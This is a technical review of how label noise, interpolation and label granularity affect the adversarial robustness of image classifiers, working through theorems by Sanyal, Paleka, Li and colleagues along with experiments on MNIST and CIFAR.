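Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turn this idea into a theorem about adversarial error, the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the radius makes the classifier wrong. Their Theorem 1 considers two classes and k balls of radius ρ in the space of inputs. Together the balls contain at least a share c₁ of all inputs, and each contains at least c₂/k, where c₂ is no larger than c₁. All the inputs in a ball have the same true class. Someone draws m training inputs at random, and each label flips with probability η. If

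m ≥ (k / (η · c₂)) · log(k/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at a perturbation radius of 2ρ.

To prove this, consider one ball. Each training input lands in it and receives a flipped label with probability at least η · c₂/k, so the chance that this never happens in m draws is at most exp(−η · c₂ · m/k). The condition on m makes this at most δ/k. By a union bound over the k balls, every ball contains a mislabelled input with probability at least 1 − δ. The classifier gives the wrong answer at that input, and an attacker can reach it from anywhere else in the ball by moving an input at most 2ρ. The whole ball has one true class, so this move isn't a semantic shift and the classifier's answer is an error.

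Suppose 100 balls share all the inputs equally, which makes c₁ and c₂ both 1. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the guarantee may fail with a probability of 5%, the theorem requires 10,000 · log(2,000), or about 76,000, training inputs. About 760 of them have wrong labels, an average of 7.6 per ball. An attacker can then fool any classifier that fits the training set, and can do so on every input. The number of training inputs is large because the theorem requires a wrong label in every ball. With 10,000 training inputs, there would be about 100 wrong labels and roughly 63 of the balls would contain at least one, so the attacker could succeed on about 63% of inputs.

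The theorem holds for any kind of classifier that fits every training label, even one that errs only at the exact mislabelled points and so has practically no test error. The data must also form dense clusters. For an attack at 8/255, that would require many near-duplicate photographs, which Dong and colleagues' Lemma 4.4 also requires.

Whether a model can fit wrong labels depends on which functions it can represent. Sanyal and colleagues construct data on a line, in short intervals around whole numbers, with one true class per interval and some training labels flipped. A classifier that first rounds its input to the nearest whole number gives the same answer throughout each interval, so it can't fit the flipped labels. With enough data, it learns the majority label in every interval and makes no errors on new points, even if an attacker shifts them by almost 0.25. A classifier made of arbitrary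 intervals can fit the training set perfectly by putting a tiny interval around each flipped point. It also makes no errors on new points, but its adversarial error is at least 10%.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

Sanyal and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction on a task called toy-MNIST. They took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training images by adding Gaussian noise, and flipped a share of the labels. They then trained a small network on these images and attacked it with 400-step PGD at an l-infinity radius of 64/255. With weak Gaussian noise, the images of each digit were nearly identical, so the network couldn't fit the flipped labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. Stronger Gaussian noise gave each image enough individual detail for the network to memorise its label. At a variance of 1, test error stayed close to zero over a range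 of flip rates while adversarial error rose sharply.

They also plotted the network's internal representation of the images in two dimensions. Perturbed 0s that the network classified as 1s lay close to training 0s mislabelled as 1s. After 20 iterations, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and there were far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted both. This may be one reason early stopping improves robustness.

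The theorem can't fully explain the toy-MNIST result. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a variance of 1 makes most pixels differ by more than 64/255 between two images of the same digit. The attacker therefore couldn't have turned a test image into a mislabelled training image. The network must have extended the wrong label to images well away from the mislabelled one.

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to different shares of the training images in the full MNIST dataset. Adversarial error under 20-step PGD rose sharply with that share, while clean test error grew much more slowly. Removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust, however. The researchers also attribute adversarial examples to decision boundaries that are too simple, an idea they test with finer labels.

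### A more general law and its limits

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, drop the assumptions that each ball is dense and has only one class. They take any closed and bounded region C that contains a share μ(C) of the inputs, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) · η)) · log(2N/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training labels has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4 at radius ρ.

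The factor of a quarter comes from two steps in the proof. First, the proof is restricted to whichever of the two classes makes up at least half of C. Some of the balls that cover this class may be almost empty, so the proof then discards every ball that contains less than 1/(2N) of the class's inputs, which removes at most half of those inputs. The remaining balls are dense enough for each to contain a mislabelled training input.

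With 100 balls, 1% wrong labels and a 5% chance of failure, this condition requires about 660,000 training inputs, and it guarantees only that the adversarial error is at least 25%. The older theorem gives a better guarantee for such neatly clustered data, but the newer one applies to any data in a bounded region.

For images, however, N is enormous. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so covering all possible images at an l-infinity radius of 0.2 takes 5 to the power of 784 balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Paleka and Sanyal give a rough estimate of 10⁷⁸⁴ training images. No dataset could be that large, yet the effect appeared on MNIST with at most 60,000 training images. The requirement would be lower if the images filled only a small part of the space, but Paleka and Sanyal show that this can't be the whole explanation. In the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial error reached about 80%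 at a radius of 0.001 with 70% label noise, and at 0.004 with 10%. For the law to produce both results, the CIFAR-10 images would have to vary in fewer than two dimensions.

Paleka and Sanyal construct data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with a training set of 1.01^d points. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, that is about 19 trillion points. The points are so far apart that a classifier can fit every wrong label, err only at those exact points, and still be almost perfectly robust to perturbations of radius below a quarter. Even a better proof therefore could not show that wrong labels alone force a classifier to be vulnerable at realistic sample sizes.

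Real networks must be vulnerable because of how they fit wrong labels (their inductive bias). Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a horizontal line in a plane. One type of classifier fits a wrong label with a T-shaped region, whose narrow stem touches the line only at the mislabelled point and whose wide head extends above the neighbouring points. The neighbours are classified correctly until an attacker moves them slightly upwards, into the head. A few wrong labels can therefore expose a large share of the data to attack. This is only an illustration, but it is consistent with the toy-MNIST result, in which the wrong answer also spread well beyond the training image. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, without proof, that simple neural networks become vulnerable at sample sizes that grow only polynomially with the dimension and the size of the network.

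### Where the errors fall

The theorems assume that label errors are random, whereas a poisoner deliberately places wrong labels where they do the most damage. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random errors still cause at least half as much adversarial error as the best poisoning if the perturbation radius is twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

Human labelling errors seem to harm robustness less than random ones, perhaps because people mostly mislabel unusual images. Suppose half of all inputs belong to a few dense groups and the other half to many sparse ones. Random errors soon land in every dense group, and any classifier that fits them is vulnerable there. If the same number of errors occurs only in the sparse groups, some classifier can fit them all and remain almost fully robust, because each error exposes only the few inputs in its own group.

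To test this on photographs, Paleka and Sanyal used new labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each chosen by a majority vote of three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on CIFAR-100. Networks trained until they fitted the human labels were more robust to PGD than networks trained with the same share of random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled also had higher memorisation scores, meaning that a network's loss on them rises more if they are left out of training. This suggests that these images are unusual.

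Human and random label errors also differ in the wrong class they assign. A person is more likely to call a dog a cat than a truck, while random noise makes both mistakes equally often. This could make human errors less harmful, whether or not they fall on rare images. A fairer test would keep the same images mislabelled but replace the human mistakes with random wrong classes. All these networks had ordinary training, so they would have had little robustness at the usual radius of 8/255 even with correct labels.

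### Adversarial training on wrong labels

Adversarial training makes wrong labels harder to fit, because if a photograph of a spaniel is labelled "cat", the network has to classify every perturbed version that the attack finds as "cat".

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network, at the usual radius of 0.3, failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. It still fitted around 7,000 wrong labels, since 15% of the training set is 9,000 images and about 8,100 of those would be wrong, given that a random label is right about one time in ten.

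Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, attribute this resistance to a smoothing effect. In a two-dimensional example, ordinary training produced a small island of the wrong class around each mislabelled point. These islands shrank as the researchers used more attack steps in training, and disappeared at four steps. Correctly labelled points surround each mislabelled one, and adversarial training extends their labels into the space around them, leaving no room for an island.

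The researchers found a similar effect on CIFAR-10 with 20% or 40% random label errors. They sampled 100 points around each mislabelled image and measured how uncertain the network was there. Ordinary networks became confident after about epoch 60, while adversarially trained ones stayed uncertain. By epoch 100, ordinary networks fitted the wrong and correct labels equally well, but adversarially trained networks still fitted the wrong labels much less well. The explanation for points in a plane must apply more loosely to photographs, because the allowed ranges around different photographs rarely overlap. A flexible enough network can therefore still fit every label, and the resistance to fitting wrong labels may not last.

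Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nrat*, tested how wrong labels affect robust accuracy. (This is not the Chen of the self-distillation study.) They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 for 200 epochs, randomly changing a share of the training labels to other classes and leaving the test labels unchanged. The table gives clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy, first at the best checkpoint and then at the last.

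| Share of wrong labels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.18% / 85.73% | 47.40% / 41.75% |
| 20% | 81.77% / 76.88% | 46.04% / 29.18% |
| 40% | 77.25% / 69.21% | 44.38% / 26.67% |

Training with 20% wrong labels lowers robust accuracy by only 1.4 points at the best checkpoint, but by 12.6 points at the last epoch. With wrong labels, clean accuracy also declines late in training, which Chen and colleagues call double overfitting. They lowered the initial learning rate for some noise levels because training would otherwise have collapsed. Since the learning rate also affects robust overfitting, it may explain part of the difference between noise levels.

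These results mostly agree with those of Zhu and colleagues, who find that wrong labels harm adversarial training less than ordinary training. They measure mainly clean accuracy, and acknowledge that some harm remains on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues compare adversarial training on clean and noisy labels, and find that noise lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images. So adversarial training can resist wrong labels better than ordinary training and still do worse with them than without them. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced suspected wrong labels during adversarial training, and the network then classified attacked images more accurately.

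The two studies disagree about late training. Zhu and colleagues saw no obvious overfitting in the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks, whereas Chen and colleagues saw a drop of almost five points at 20% noise. Training length is a likely reason, since runs lasted 100 epochs in the earlier study and 200 in the later one. The network may fit few of the wrong labels at first and memorise many of them later, once the learning rate is low. Early stopping would then preserve most of the benefit of smoothing. Tracking how well the network fits the wrong labels over all 200 epochs would test this.

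The kind of error also affects robustness. When Chen and colleagues swapped labels only between similar classes, such as cat and dog, the last checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 38.99% at a noise rate of 20%, almost ten points higher than with random errors. These swaps affect only eight of the ten classes, so there may also have been fewer wrong labels.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

The method that Chen and colleagues propose, NRAT, keeps the wrong labels but changes the loss. It relies on losses that add up to a constant C over all K possible labels, whatever the network predicts. If a share η of the labels changes to random other classes, the expected loss for an image with the true label y is

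(1 − η) · L(y) + (η / (K − 1)) · (C − L(y))

The part that depends on the prediction is L(y) multiplied by 1 − η · K/(K − 1). With ten classes, this factor is positive as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong, so the same predictions minimise the loss under the noisy labels and the true ones. Cross-entropy lacks this property. It grows without limit as the predicted probability of the assigned label approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can dominate the training updates.

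NRAT uses such a loss for the clean image in TRADES and adds a symmetric version of the penalty on the difference between the clean and perturbed predictions. With 40% random label errors, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the last epoch was 47.15%, against 24.47% for TRADES. Some of the other AutoAttack figures are puzzling, because NRAT's best checkpoint scores 46.32% with clean labels but 55.38% with 20% wrong labels, while its accuracy under PGD is almost the same. The reduction in late overfitting is more convincing because it also appears under PGD, where NRAT ends at 48.88% and TRADES at 26.12%.

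*Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), presents a method that discards labels that disagree strongly with the network's predictions and continues to train on those images without labels. The method is designed for training sets that contain both wrong labels and tampered images. Its goal is high accuracy on clean test images, so it doesn't address robustness to attacks after training.

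### Recent work outside image classification

*FrameShield* (2025) argues that adversarial training amplifies label errors in video anomaly detection, where models often train on pseudo-labels assigned by an algorithm rather than a person. If an anomalous frame is labelled "normal", an attack that raises the loss exaggerates its anomalous features. The training procedure, which selects frames from each video to compute the loss, then keeps selecting the mislabelled frame, and the model may never converge. This is the opposite of the smoothing that Zhu and colleagues describe, possibly because the selection step gives a few mislabelled frames much more influence than a single image has in ordinary classification.

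*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) addresses the same question for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class.

### Rare images that resemble errors

A training set might contain a spaniel mislabelled "cat" and three correctly labelled hairless cats among thousands of furry ones. For a network, the hairless cats are as atypical of the "cat" class as the spaniel is, and adversarial training tends to leave both unlearned. This does no harm in the spaniel's case, but failing to learn the hairless cats lowers clean accuracy, because the test set is likely to contain similar ones.

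Sanyal and colleagues looked for such images in CIFAR-10 using self-influence, which measures how much more likely a network is to classify an image correctly if that image was in its training set. A hairless cat would score high, because pictures of other cats are little help in recognising it. Training images that an adversarially trained network misclassified, but an ordinary one didn't, had higher self-influence than other images of their class. They also found pairs of nearly identical training and test images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST that the adversarially trained network got wrong and the ordinary one got right. They picked these pairs by hand, so the examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

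A simpler experiment used circles of different sizes scattered over a plane, with all the points in each circle given the same class. Ordinary training classified every circle correctly but left some of them very close to a decision boundary. Adversarial training kept the boundary well away from the large circles but misclassified some of the small ones, even though every label was correct.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images more as the radius grows. Sanyal and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training correctly classified 99.98% of its clean training images and 95.25% of clean test images. With adversarial training at an l2 radius of 0.25, the figures were 97.23% and 92.77%, and at a radius of 1 they were 86.03% and 81.62%. If the dataset was CIFAR-10, as seems likely, the network trained at radius 1 misclassified about 7,000 training images, almost certainly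 many more than have wrong labels. Test accuracy fell by nearly as much as training accuracy, which could be because the network stopped learning images that have counterparts in the test set, or because it struggled with difficult images in general.

How easily an image can be attacked doesn't cleanly separate mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones either. Zhu and colleagues counted the PGD steps needed to change the network's answer and found that mislabelled images usually needed few, but so did some correctly labelled images, including a deer against a confusing background. If people also mislabel unusual images more often, as the memorisation scores suggest, many of the wrong labels will be on rare images. Discarding every easily attacked image would then remove the errors along with the few correct examples from which a network could learn those rare cases.

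## Why coarse labels can lead a network to average its features

A network can be fragile even if every label in its training set is correct. Suppose photographs of five kinds of animal and five kinds of vehicle are labeled only "animal" or "vehicle". Any rule that separates the two groups fits the training set perfectly, including one whose decision boundary passes so close to the photographs that a small perturbation can push them across it. If each kind has its own label, the network must also distinguish the kinds within each group, and some of the simplest rules no longer fit.

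### A straight line and a checkerboard

Sanyal and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane. Their Theorem 2 places discs of one class around the grid points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, and discs of the other class around (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) and so on. The two classes form parallel diagonal rows 0.707 apart, so a straight line midway between them makes no errors if the discs' radius is below 0.354. In the proof, the radius is at least 0.346, which leaves a gap of at most 0.008 on each side of the line.

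Another rule rounds both coordinates to the nearest whole number and checks whether their sum is even or odd. It also makes no errors, and its checkerboard boundary is half a unit from every grid point and at least 0.146 from the edge of any disc. With discs of radius 0.346, an attacker who can move points by 0.145 pushes about 14% of them across the straight line and none across the checkerboard boundary. The second rule looks more complicated, but it has only two versions, depending on which class gets the even sums, and one labelled point is enough to choose between them.

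The theorem guarantees much less than 14%. It states that every straight line without errors has an adversarial error of at least 0.05% once the perturbation radius exceeds a certain threshold. The theorem is stated for a range of thresholds, but the proof covers only 0.02.

If each disc has its own label, the straight line alone can no longer separate all the classes. But a classifier could keep that line and add short boundaries between neighbouring discs in the same row. It would then fit all the fine labels, yet attacks across the line would be as easy as before. The benefit of fine labels therefore depends on which of the many possible solutions training finds.

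### Ten clusters and two labels

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) work out which solution gradient descent finds for one type of data and network. The data form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres, μ₁ to μ_k, all have length √d and are at right angles to each other. Each input is a randomly chosen centre plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in every dimension. Each of the two classes contains about half of the clusters. For example, the clusters could be five kinds of animal and five kinds of vehicle, with training labels that give only "animal" or "vehicle".

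The noise is about as long as the centre, but it points in a random direction, so its component along any given direction is usually only about 1 in size. The centre has length √d, so the clusters are easy to tell apart when the dimension d is large.

The network has a single layer of hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies the entries of the input x by its weights w, adds up the products to get the inner product ⟨w, x⟩, and adds a constant b. The ReLU function then replaces a negative result with zero. Half of the neurons count towards "animal" and half towards "vehicle":

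f(x) = average of ReLU(⟨w, x⟩ + b) over the animal neurons − the same average over the vehicle neurons

The network classifies x as an animal if f(x) is positive. Li and colleagues keep this second step fixed and train only the neurons' weights and constants, using gradient descent without any attack. The loss is log(1 + exp(−q)), where the margin q is f(x) for animals and −f(x) for vehicles.

### Why the weights become averages

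The weights start as tiny random numbers, so f(x) is close to zero for every input and all inputs affect the first update about equally. For an animal neuron, the update adds a small multiple of every animal input that activates it (makes its output positive) and subtracts a small multiple of every vehicle input that activates it.

At first, each neuron responds by chance to some inputs from every cluster. The inner product of two cat inputs is about d, while that of a cat input and a dog input is close to zero. Adding a few cat inputs to a neuron's weights therefore makes it respond to all cats, and adding a few dog inputs makes it also respond to all dogs. Li and colleagues prove that after a single update, every animal input activates every animal neuron.

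From then on, each cat input pushes all the animal neurons towards the cat centre, and each dog input pushes the same neurons towards the dog centre. The strength of the push is 1/(1 + exp(q)), where q is the input's margin, so inputs with smaller margins push harder, which keeps the clusters in balance. If the margin is 1 for cats and 2 for dogs, each cat input pushes with a strength of 0.27 and each dog input with 0.12, so the margin for cats catches up. A vehicle input pushes an animal neuron away only while it activates that neuron. After that the gradient is zero, so the neuron's weights never contain more than traces of the vehicle centres.

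The clusters have similar numbers of training inputs, so these pushes add nearly equal amounts of each animal centre. According to Theorem 4.5, the weights of every animal neuron end up close to

w = (λ/d) · (sum of the animal centres)

where λ grows roughly with the logarithm of the training time. This vector points in the direction of the average animal centre, and the vehicle neurons end up with the corresponding vector for vehicles. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging because they treat each cluster centre as a feature. The resulting network classifies almost all clean inputs correctly, but its robust accuracy is close to zero at an l2 radius proportional to √(d/k).

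More training data would not prevent this. The proof already assumes a large training set, and every additional cat or dog would have the same label and update the same neurons.

### How far an attacker has to go

Suppose there are 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR image, and ten clusters, five in each class. We ignore the noise and start from the cat centre, μ₁. Its inner product with the sum of the animal centres is d, because the other four animal centres are at right angles to it, and its inner product with the sum of the vehicle centres is 0.

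The attacker subtracts a fraction t of each animal centre and adds the same fraction of each vehicle centre. Each of the five animal centres lowers the first inner product by td, so it falls to d(1 − 5t), while the second rises to 5td. The two are equal at t = 0.1, and any larger value changes the answer to "vehicle". At that point the perturbation consists of ten vectors at right angles, each of length 0.1 · √d, so its total length is

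√10 · 0.1 · √3072 = √(3072/10) = 17.5

With k clusters, the same calculation gives √(d/k). No shorter perturbation works, because this one takes the most direct route to the boundary.

The perturbed input is 0.9 times the cat centre, minus a tenth of each other animal centre, plus a tenth of each vehicle centre. It is 17.5 from the cat centre and 72.3 from the nearest vehicle centre, so the perturbation isn't a semantic shift. The network misclassifies the input because its neurons add up many small changes. In units of d, the cat's contribution to the animal neurons falls only from 1 to 0.9, but the other four animals subtract a total of 0.4 from those neurons, and the vehicles add a total of 0.5 to the vehicle neurons.

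An ideal rule would assign every input to the class of its nearest centre. Two centres at right angles are √(2d) = 78.4 apart, and the boundary between them is halfway, so this rule withstands any perturbation shorter than

√(2d)/2 = 39.2

No classifier can withstand longer perturbations around both a cat and a truck, because the allowed ranges would overlap. Averaging therefore reduces the safe distance by a factor of √(k/2), about 2.2 for ten clusters, and the reduction grows with the number of clusters behind each coarse label.

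Adding the noise back usually changes both distances by only about 1. The noise vector has a length of about 55, but almost all of it runs parallel to the boundary, while the attack's 17.5 leads straight towards it. (These lengths can't be compared with the l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.)

### One direction for each cluster

In Li and colleagues' second setting, each training input has the label of its cluster, such as "cat" or "truck". The network has a separate group of neurons for each of the k labels, and the average output of a group is the logit for its label. Training uses softmax and cross-entropy. The network's coarse output is the total probability of the five animal labels minus that of the five vehicle labels.

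Finer labels change how an input moves the neurons it activates. At the start, all ten probabilities are about 0.1. The slope of the loss for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, so a cat input pulls the cat neurons towards itself with a strength of 0.9 and pushes away every other group it activates with a strength of 0.1. With coarse labels, a cat input would also pull the dog neurons towards the cat centre, because both groups count towards "animal". With finer labels, it pushes the dog neurons away until they stop responding to cats.

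By Theorem 4.7, the weights of the neurons for cluster j end up close to (λ/d) · μ_j, a scaled copy of a single centre. Li and colleagues call this feature decoupling. The attack that fooled the averaging network lowers this network's cat logit from λ to 0.9λ and raises each vehicle logit from 0 to 0.1λ, so "cat" still has by far the highest probability. When λ is large, the softmax probabilities depend almost entirely on which logit is highest. All the centres have the same length, so the highest logit belongs to the nearest centre, and the network behaves like the ideal rule.

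A network with coarse outputs could learn separate features. Li and colleagues construct one with a neuron for each cluster, where each neuron outputs zero unless the input is at least halfway to its cluster's centre. They prove that the network withstands perturbations of length √d/3. Gradient descent doesn't find this solution, even though coarse labels allow it.

### Fine labels that leave the network fragile

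Proposition 4.8 shows that fitting fine labels perfectly does not guarantee robustness. It describes a network with one neuron per cluster. Each neuron's weights are the sum of all the cluster centres in its coarse class, with its own cluster's centre counted twice. For a noise-free cat, the logit is 2d for "cat", d for each other animal and 0 for each vehicle. "Cat" therefore leads by d, and with d = 3,072 the loss is practically zero.

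But each neuron still contains the class average. To change the coarse answer, the attacker has to raise a vehicle logit to the level of the cat logit. The gap is 2d, and the difference between the two neurons' weight vectors has length √(d(k + 6)), so the shortest perturbation that closes the gap has length 2√(d/(k + 6)). The table compares this length with those for the other two rules, for noise-free inputs in 3,072 dimensions.

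| Clusters | Averaging network | Network of Proposition 4.8 | Nearest-centre rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 39.2 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 10.8 | 39.2 |

With two clusters, the coarse and fine labels are the same, and so are the distances. With 100 clusters, the network in Proposition 4.8 loses almost three quarters of the possible distance, even though it makes no mistakes on the fine labels.

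Gradient descent avoids this solution when it starts from tiny weights, because dog inputs never pull the cat neurons towards the dog centre. If training started from the weights in Proposition 4.8, the loss would already be so small that the weights would hardly change. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a network that first learns coarse labels and then trains on fine ones. Its neurons would start the fine-label training as averages, and they might keep part of the average even after the network fits every new label.

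### Earlier proofs and a conjecture

Theorists had already shown that gradient descent can converge to a non-robust network even when a robust one exists. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), Vardi and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They attribute the non-robustness to implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions that fit the data over others. Gradient flow favours networks with a large margin relative to the size of their weights. The corresponding optimisation problem is to minimise the sum of squared weights while giving every training input a margin of at least 1. Vardi and colleagues prove that every network satisfying the standard optimality conditions for this problem (the KKT conditions) is non-robust on the data they consider.

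The noise-free example suggests why small weights and averaging go together. Suppose the network has no added constants and training can adjust both layers. One averaged neuron can then give all five animal centres a margin of 1, and so can five separate neurons, but the single neuron needs less than half the total squared weight. (The ratio is √5, the same factor by which averaging reduces the safe distance.)

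Vardi and colleagues' data consist of single points that are nearly at right angles to one another. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), by Frei, Vardi and colleagues, extends the result to clusters. Gradient flow finds a network that generalises well to new inputs from the clusters but is not robust, even though the clusters are far apart and a robust network exists. Gradient flow's implicit bias both prevents harmful overfitting and causes this fragility.

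Both results apply in the limit of infinite training and assume that training starts from a network that already classifies the training set correctly. They show that the final network is fragile but don't determine its exact weights. In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured that with small initial weights the network converges to the averaging solution, and supported this with simulations. Li and colleagues prove a version that holds after a finite number of steps. However, Min and Vidal also train the network's second layer, which the proof doesn't cover.

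*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies training from small initial weights in networks where both layers learn. In neural collapse, all inputs of a class end up with nearly the same representation inside the network. The paper does not study robustness, but the averaging network has a similar property. Its neurons respond equally to all five animal centres, so their outputs contain no information about which animal the input shows.

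### How far the theory applies to real networks

The proofs require the input dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of training inputs to be at least of order k⁷, where k is the number of clusters. Ignoring the unstated constants, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions and ten million inputs. Li and colleagues say they chose these conditions to simplify the calculations and that weaker ones may be enough.

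The proofs also use much looser bounds on distance than the worked example. For classes of equal size, the proof of Theorem 4.5 uses an attack of length 4√(d/k). With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, that length is 70, which no classifier could withstand. The proof of Theorem 4.7 guarantees robustness only up to √d/10, or 5.5. Together, the two proofs establish a benefit from fine labels only when the first distance is smaller than the second, which requires more than 1,600 clusters. With fewer clusters, the case for fine labels rests on simulations and direct calculations such as the one above.

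In Li and colleagues' simulations, averaging persisted when the centres were only nearly at right angles or differed in length, but it depended on small initial weights and a small learning rate. But small initial weights can also help. According to *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023), Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi showed that they make a network more robust when all the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace and the attack moves inputs out of it. Gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to the first layer's weights, so it can't remove the components of the random starting weights that point out of the subspace. An attacker can exploit these components, which are smaller when the starting weights are smaller.

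A more basic problem is that the coarse classes in this model are arbitrary. The cat centre is at right angles to both the dog and truck centres, so "animal" is only a list of unrelated clusters. Real animals share features such as eyes and fur, and averaging preserves shared features. Suppose half of each centre's squared length lies along a direction shared by its whole class, and the two classes' shared directions are at right angles. If training still produced the average, the distance to the boundary for ten clusters would rise from 17.5 to 30.4, while the ideal distance would stay at 39.2. Coarse labels should therefore do the most damage when they group things that look unrelated.

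Fine labels could even be harmful if Wei and colleagues are right that a network loses robustness when one-hot labels discourage it from using features that classes share. The clusters in Li and colleagues' model share no features, so separating them doesn't cause this loss. For real images, replacing "vehicle" with "car" and "truck" might help the network learn individual features but also discourage it from using wheels, which are good evidence for "vehicle". The theory doesn't show which effect would be larger.

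Real networks also have many layers. Li and colleagues suggest treating the earlier layers as a feature extractor and the last ones as the shallow network of the theory. The last layers could then average the extracted features. But a small change to the pixels can cause a large change in those features, so the calculated distances no longer apply to the image.

The theorems concern ordinary training. In the worked example, if adversarial training used coarse labels and an l2 radius of 25, the averaging network would misclassify practically every perturbed training input, while a network close to the nearest-centre rule would still classify them correctly. Separate features would then give a lower training loss even without fine labels, and adversarial training did partly separate them in a simulation by Li and colleagues. At a radius of 10, the averaging network would still classify nearly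 all perturbed inputs correctly, so separate features would reduce the loss much less. Fine labels might therefore help adversarial training most when its radius is small compared with the distance between classes.

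## What experiments show about fine and coarse labels

Researchers test whether finer labels make a real network more robust by training two networks on the same images. One learns the coarse labels. The other learns the fine labels, and a fixed rule merges its outputs into the coarse classes. The attack targets the merged outputs, and researchers score both networks only on their coarse answers.

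Suppose the coarse classes are "animal" and "vehicle", and the fine network has outputs for cat, dog, car and truck. If we merge those outputs into the coarse classes, the network is correct on a photograph of a cat when it predicts "animal", even if its highest output is "dog". An attack on the four original outputs would often stop after changing the prediction from "cat" to "dog". That change is not an error on the coarse task, so testing with this attack would make the fine network look more robust than it is.

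If the merged network answers with the group that contains its highest fine output, every perturbation that makes its coarse answer wrong also makes its fine answer wrong, but the reverse isn't true. A network's true robust accuracy is therefore never higher on the fine classes than on the coarse ones. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that networks with more classes were less robust to the fast gradient sign method, even when the total number of training images stayed the same. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports the same trend on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Neither result is evidence against training with fine labels, because each network had to distinguish all the classes it had learned.

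### Results on CIFAR and MNIST

Sanyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 100 fine labels of CIFAR-100 and added a last layer that sums the five logits in each of the 20 superclasses. They compared this model, Fine2Coarse, with a ResNet-50 trained directly on the superclasses. PGD can follow gradients through the extra layer, so the attack needed no changes. Fine2Coarse had a lower adversarial error at every radius they tested.

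Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on two coarse, two-class tasks. The MNIST task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and the CIFAR-10 task was to tell the first five classes (aeroplane, car, bird, cat and deer) from the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). They compared these networks with ones trained on all ten labels, whose outputs they merged by subtracting one group's sum of logits from the other's. As the PGD radius increased, the networks trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy than those trained on two, on both datasets and under both the l2 and l-infinity norms. Both studies present these results as curves, and the text gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

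The CIFAR-10 grouping favours fine labels. It puts cats with aeroplanes rather than dogs, and the theory predicts that coarse labels do the most damage when they group things that look unrelated. The CIFAR-100 superclasses are much closer to the labels people actually use, so the Fine2Coarse result is more relevant in practice.

Fine labels could improve accuracy under attack partly by improving clean accuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) found that fine labels improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the benefit shrank as the number of coarse classes rose from 5 to 20 and was negligible beyond 15. Sanyal and colleagues used 20 coarse classes, so higher clean accuracy probably doesn't explain their result. It might explain more of the result with two classes.

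There is also evidence in the opposite direction. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) reports that, on tasks that separate one class from all the others, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes used in training rose. On the feature-averaging account it should have risen, because a single label for "everything else" groups many unrelated things. The conflict may come from the choice of coarse classes. The same paper examines classifiers that choose a coarse group and then a fine class within it. The first stage was more robust when it separated animals from objects than when it separated the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. A benefit found for one grouping may therefore not hold for another.

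### Whether the neurons average

Li and colleagues also looked for feature averaging inside trained networks. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with the shallow network from their theory, and trained only the last two layers, once with two labels and once with ten. They defined the feature of each of the ten classes as the average output of the earlier layers on that class's images. They then measured the cosine of the angle between each feature and each neuron's weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

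With two labels, the weights in each group had nearly equal cosines with all five features of their own group, and lower cosines with the other five. With ten labels, each set of weights lined up mainly with one feature. Both results match the theory's predictions.

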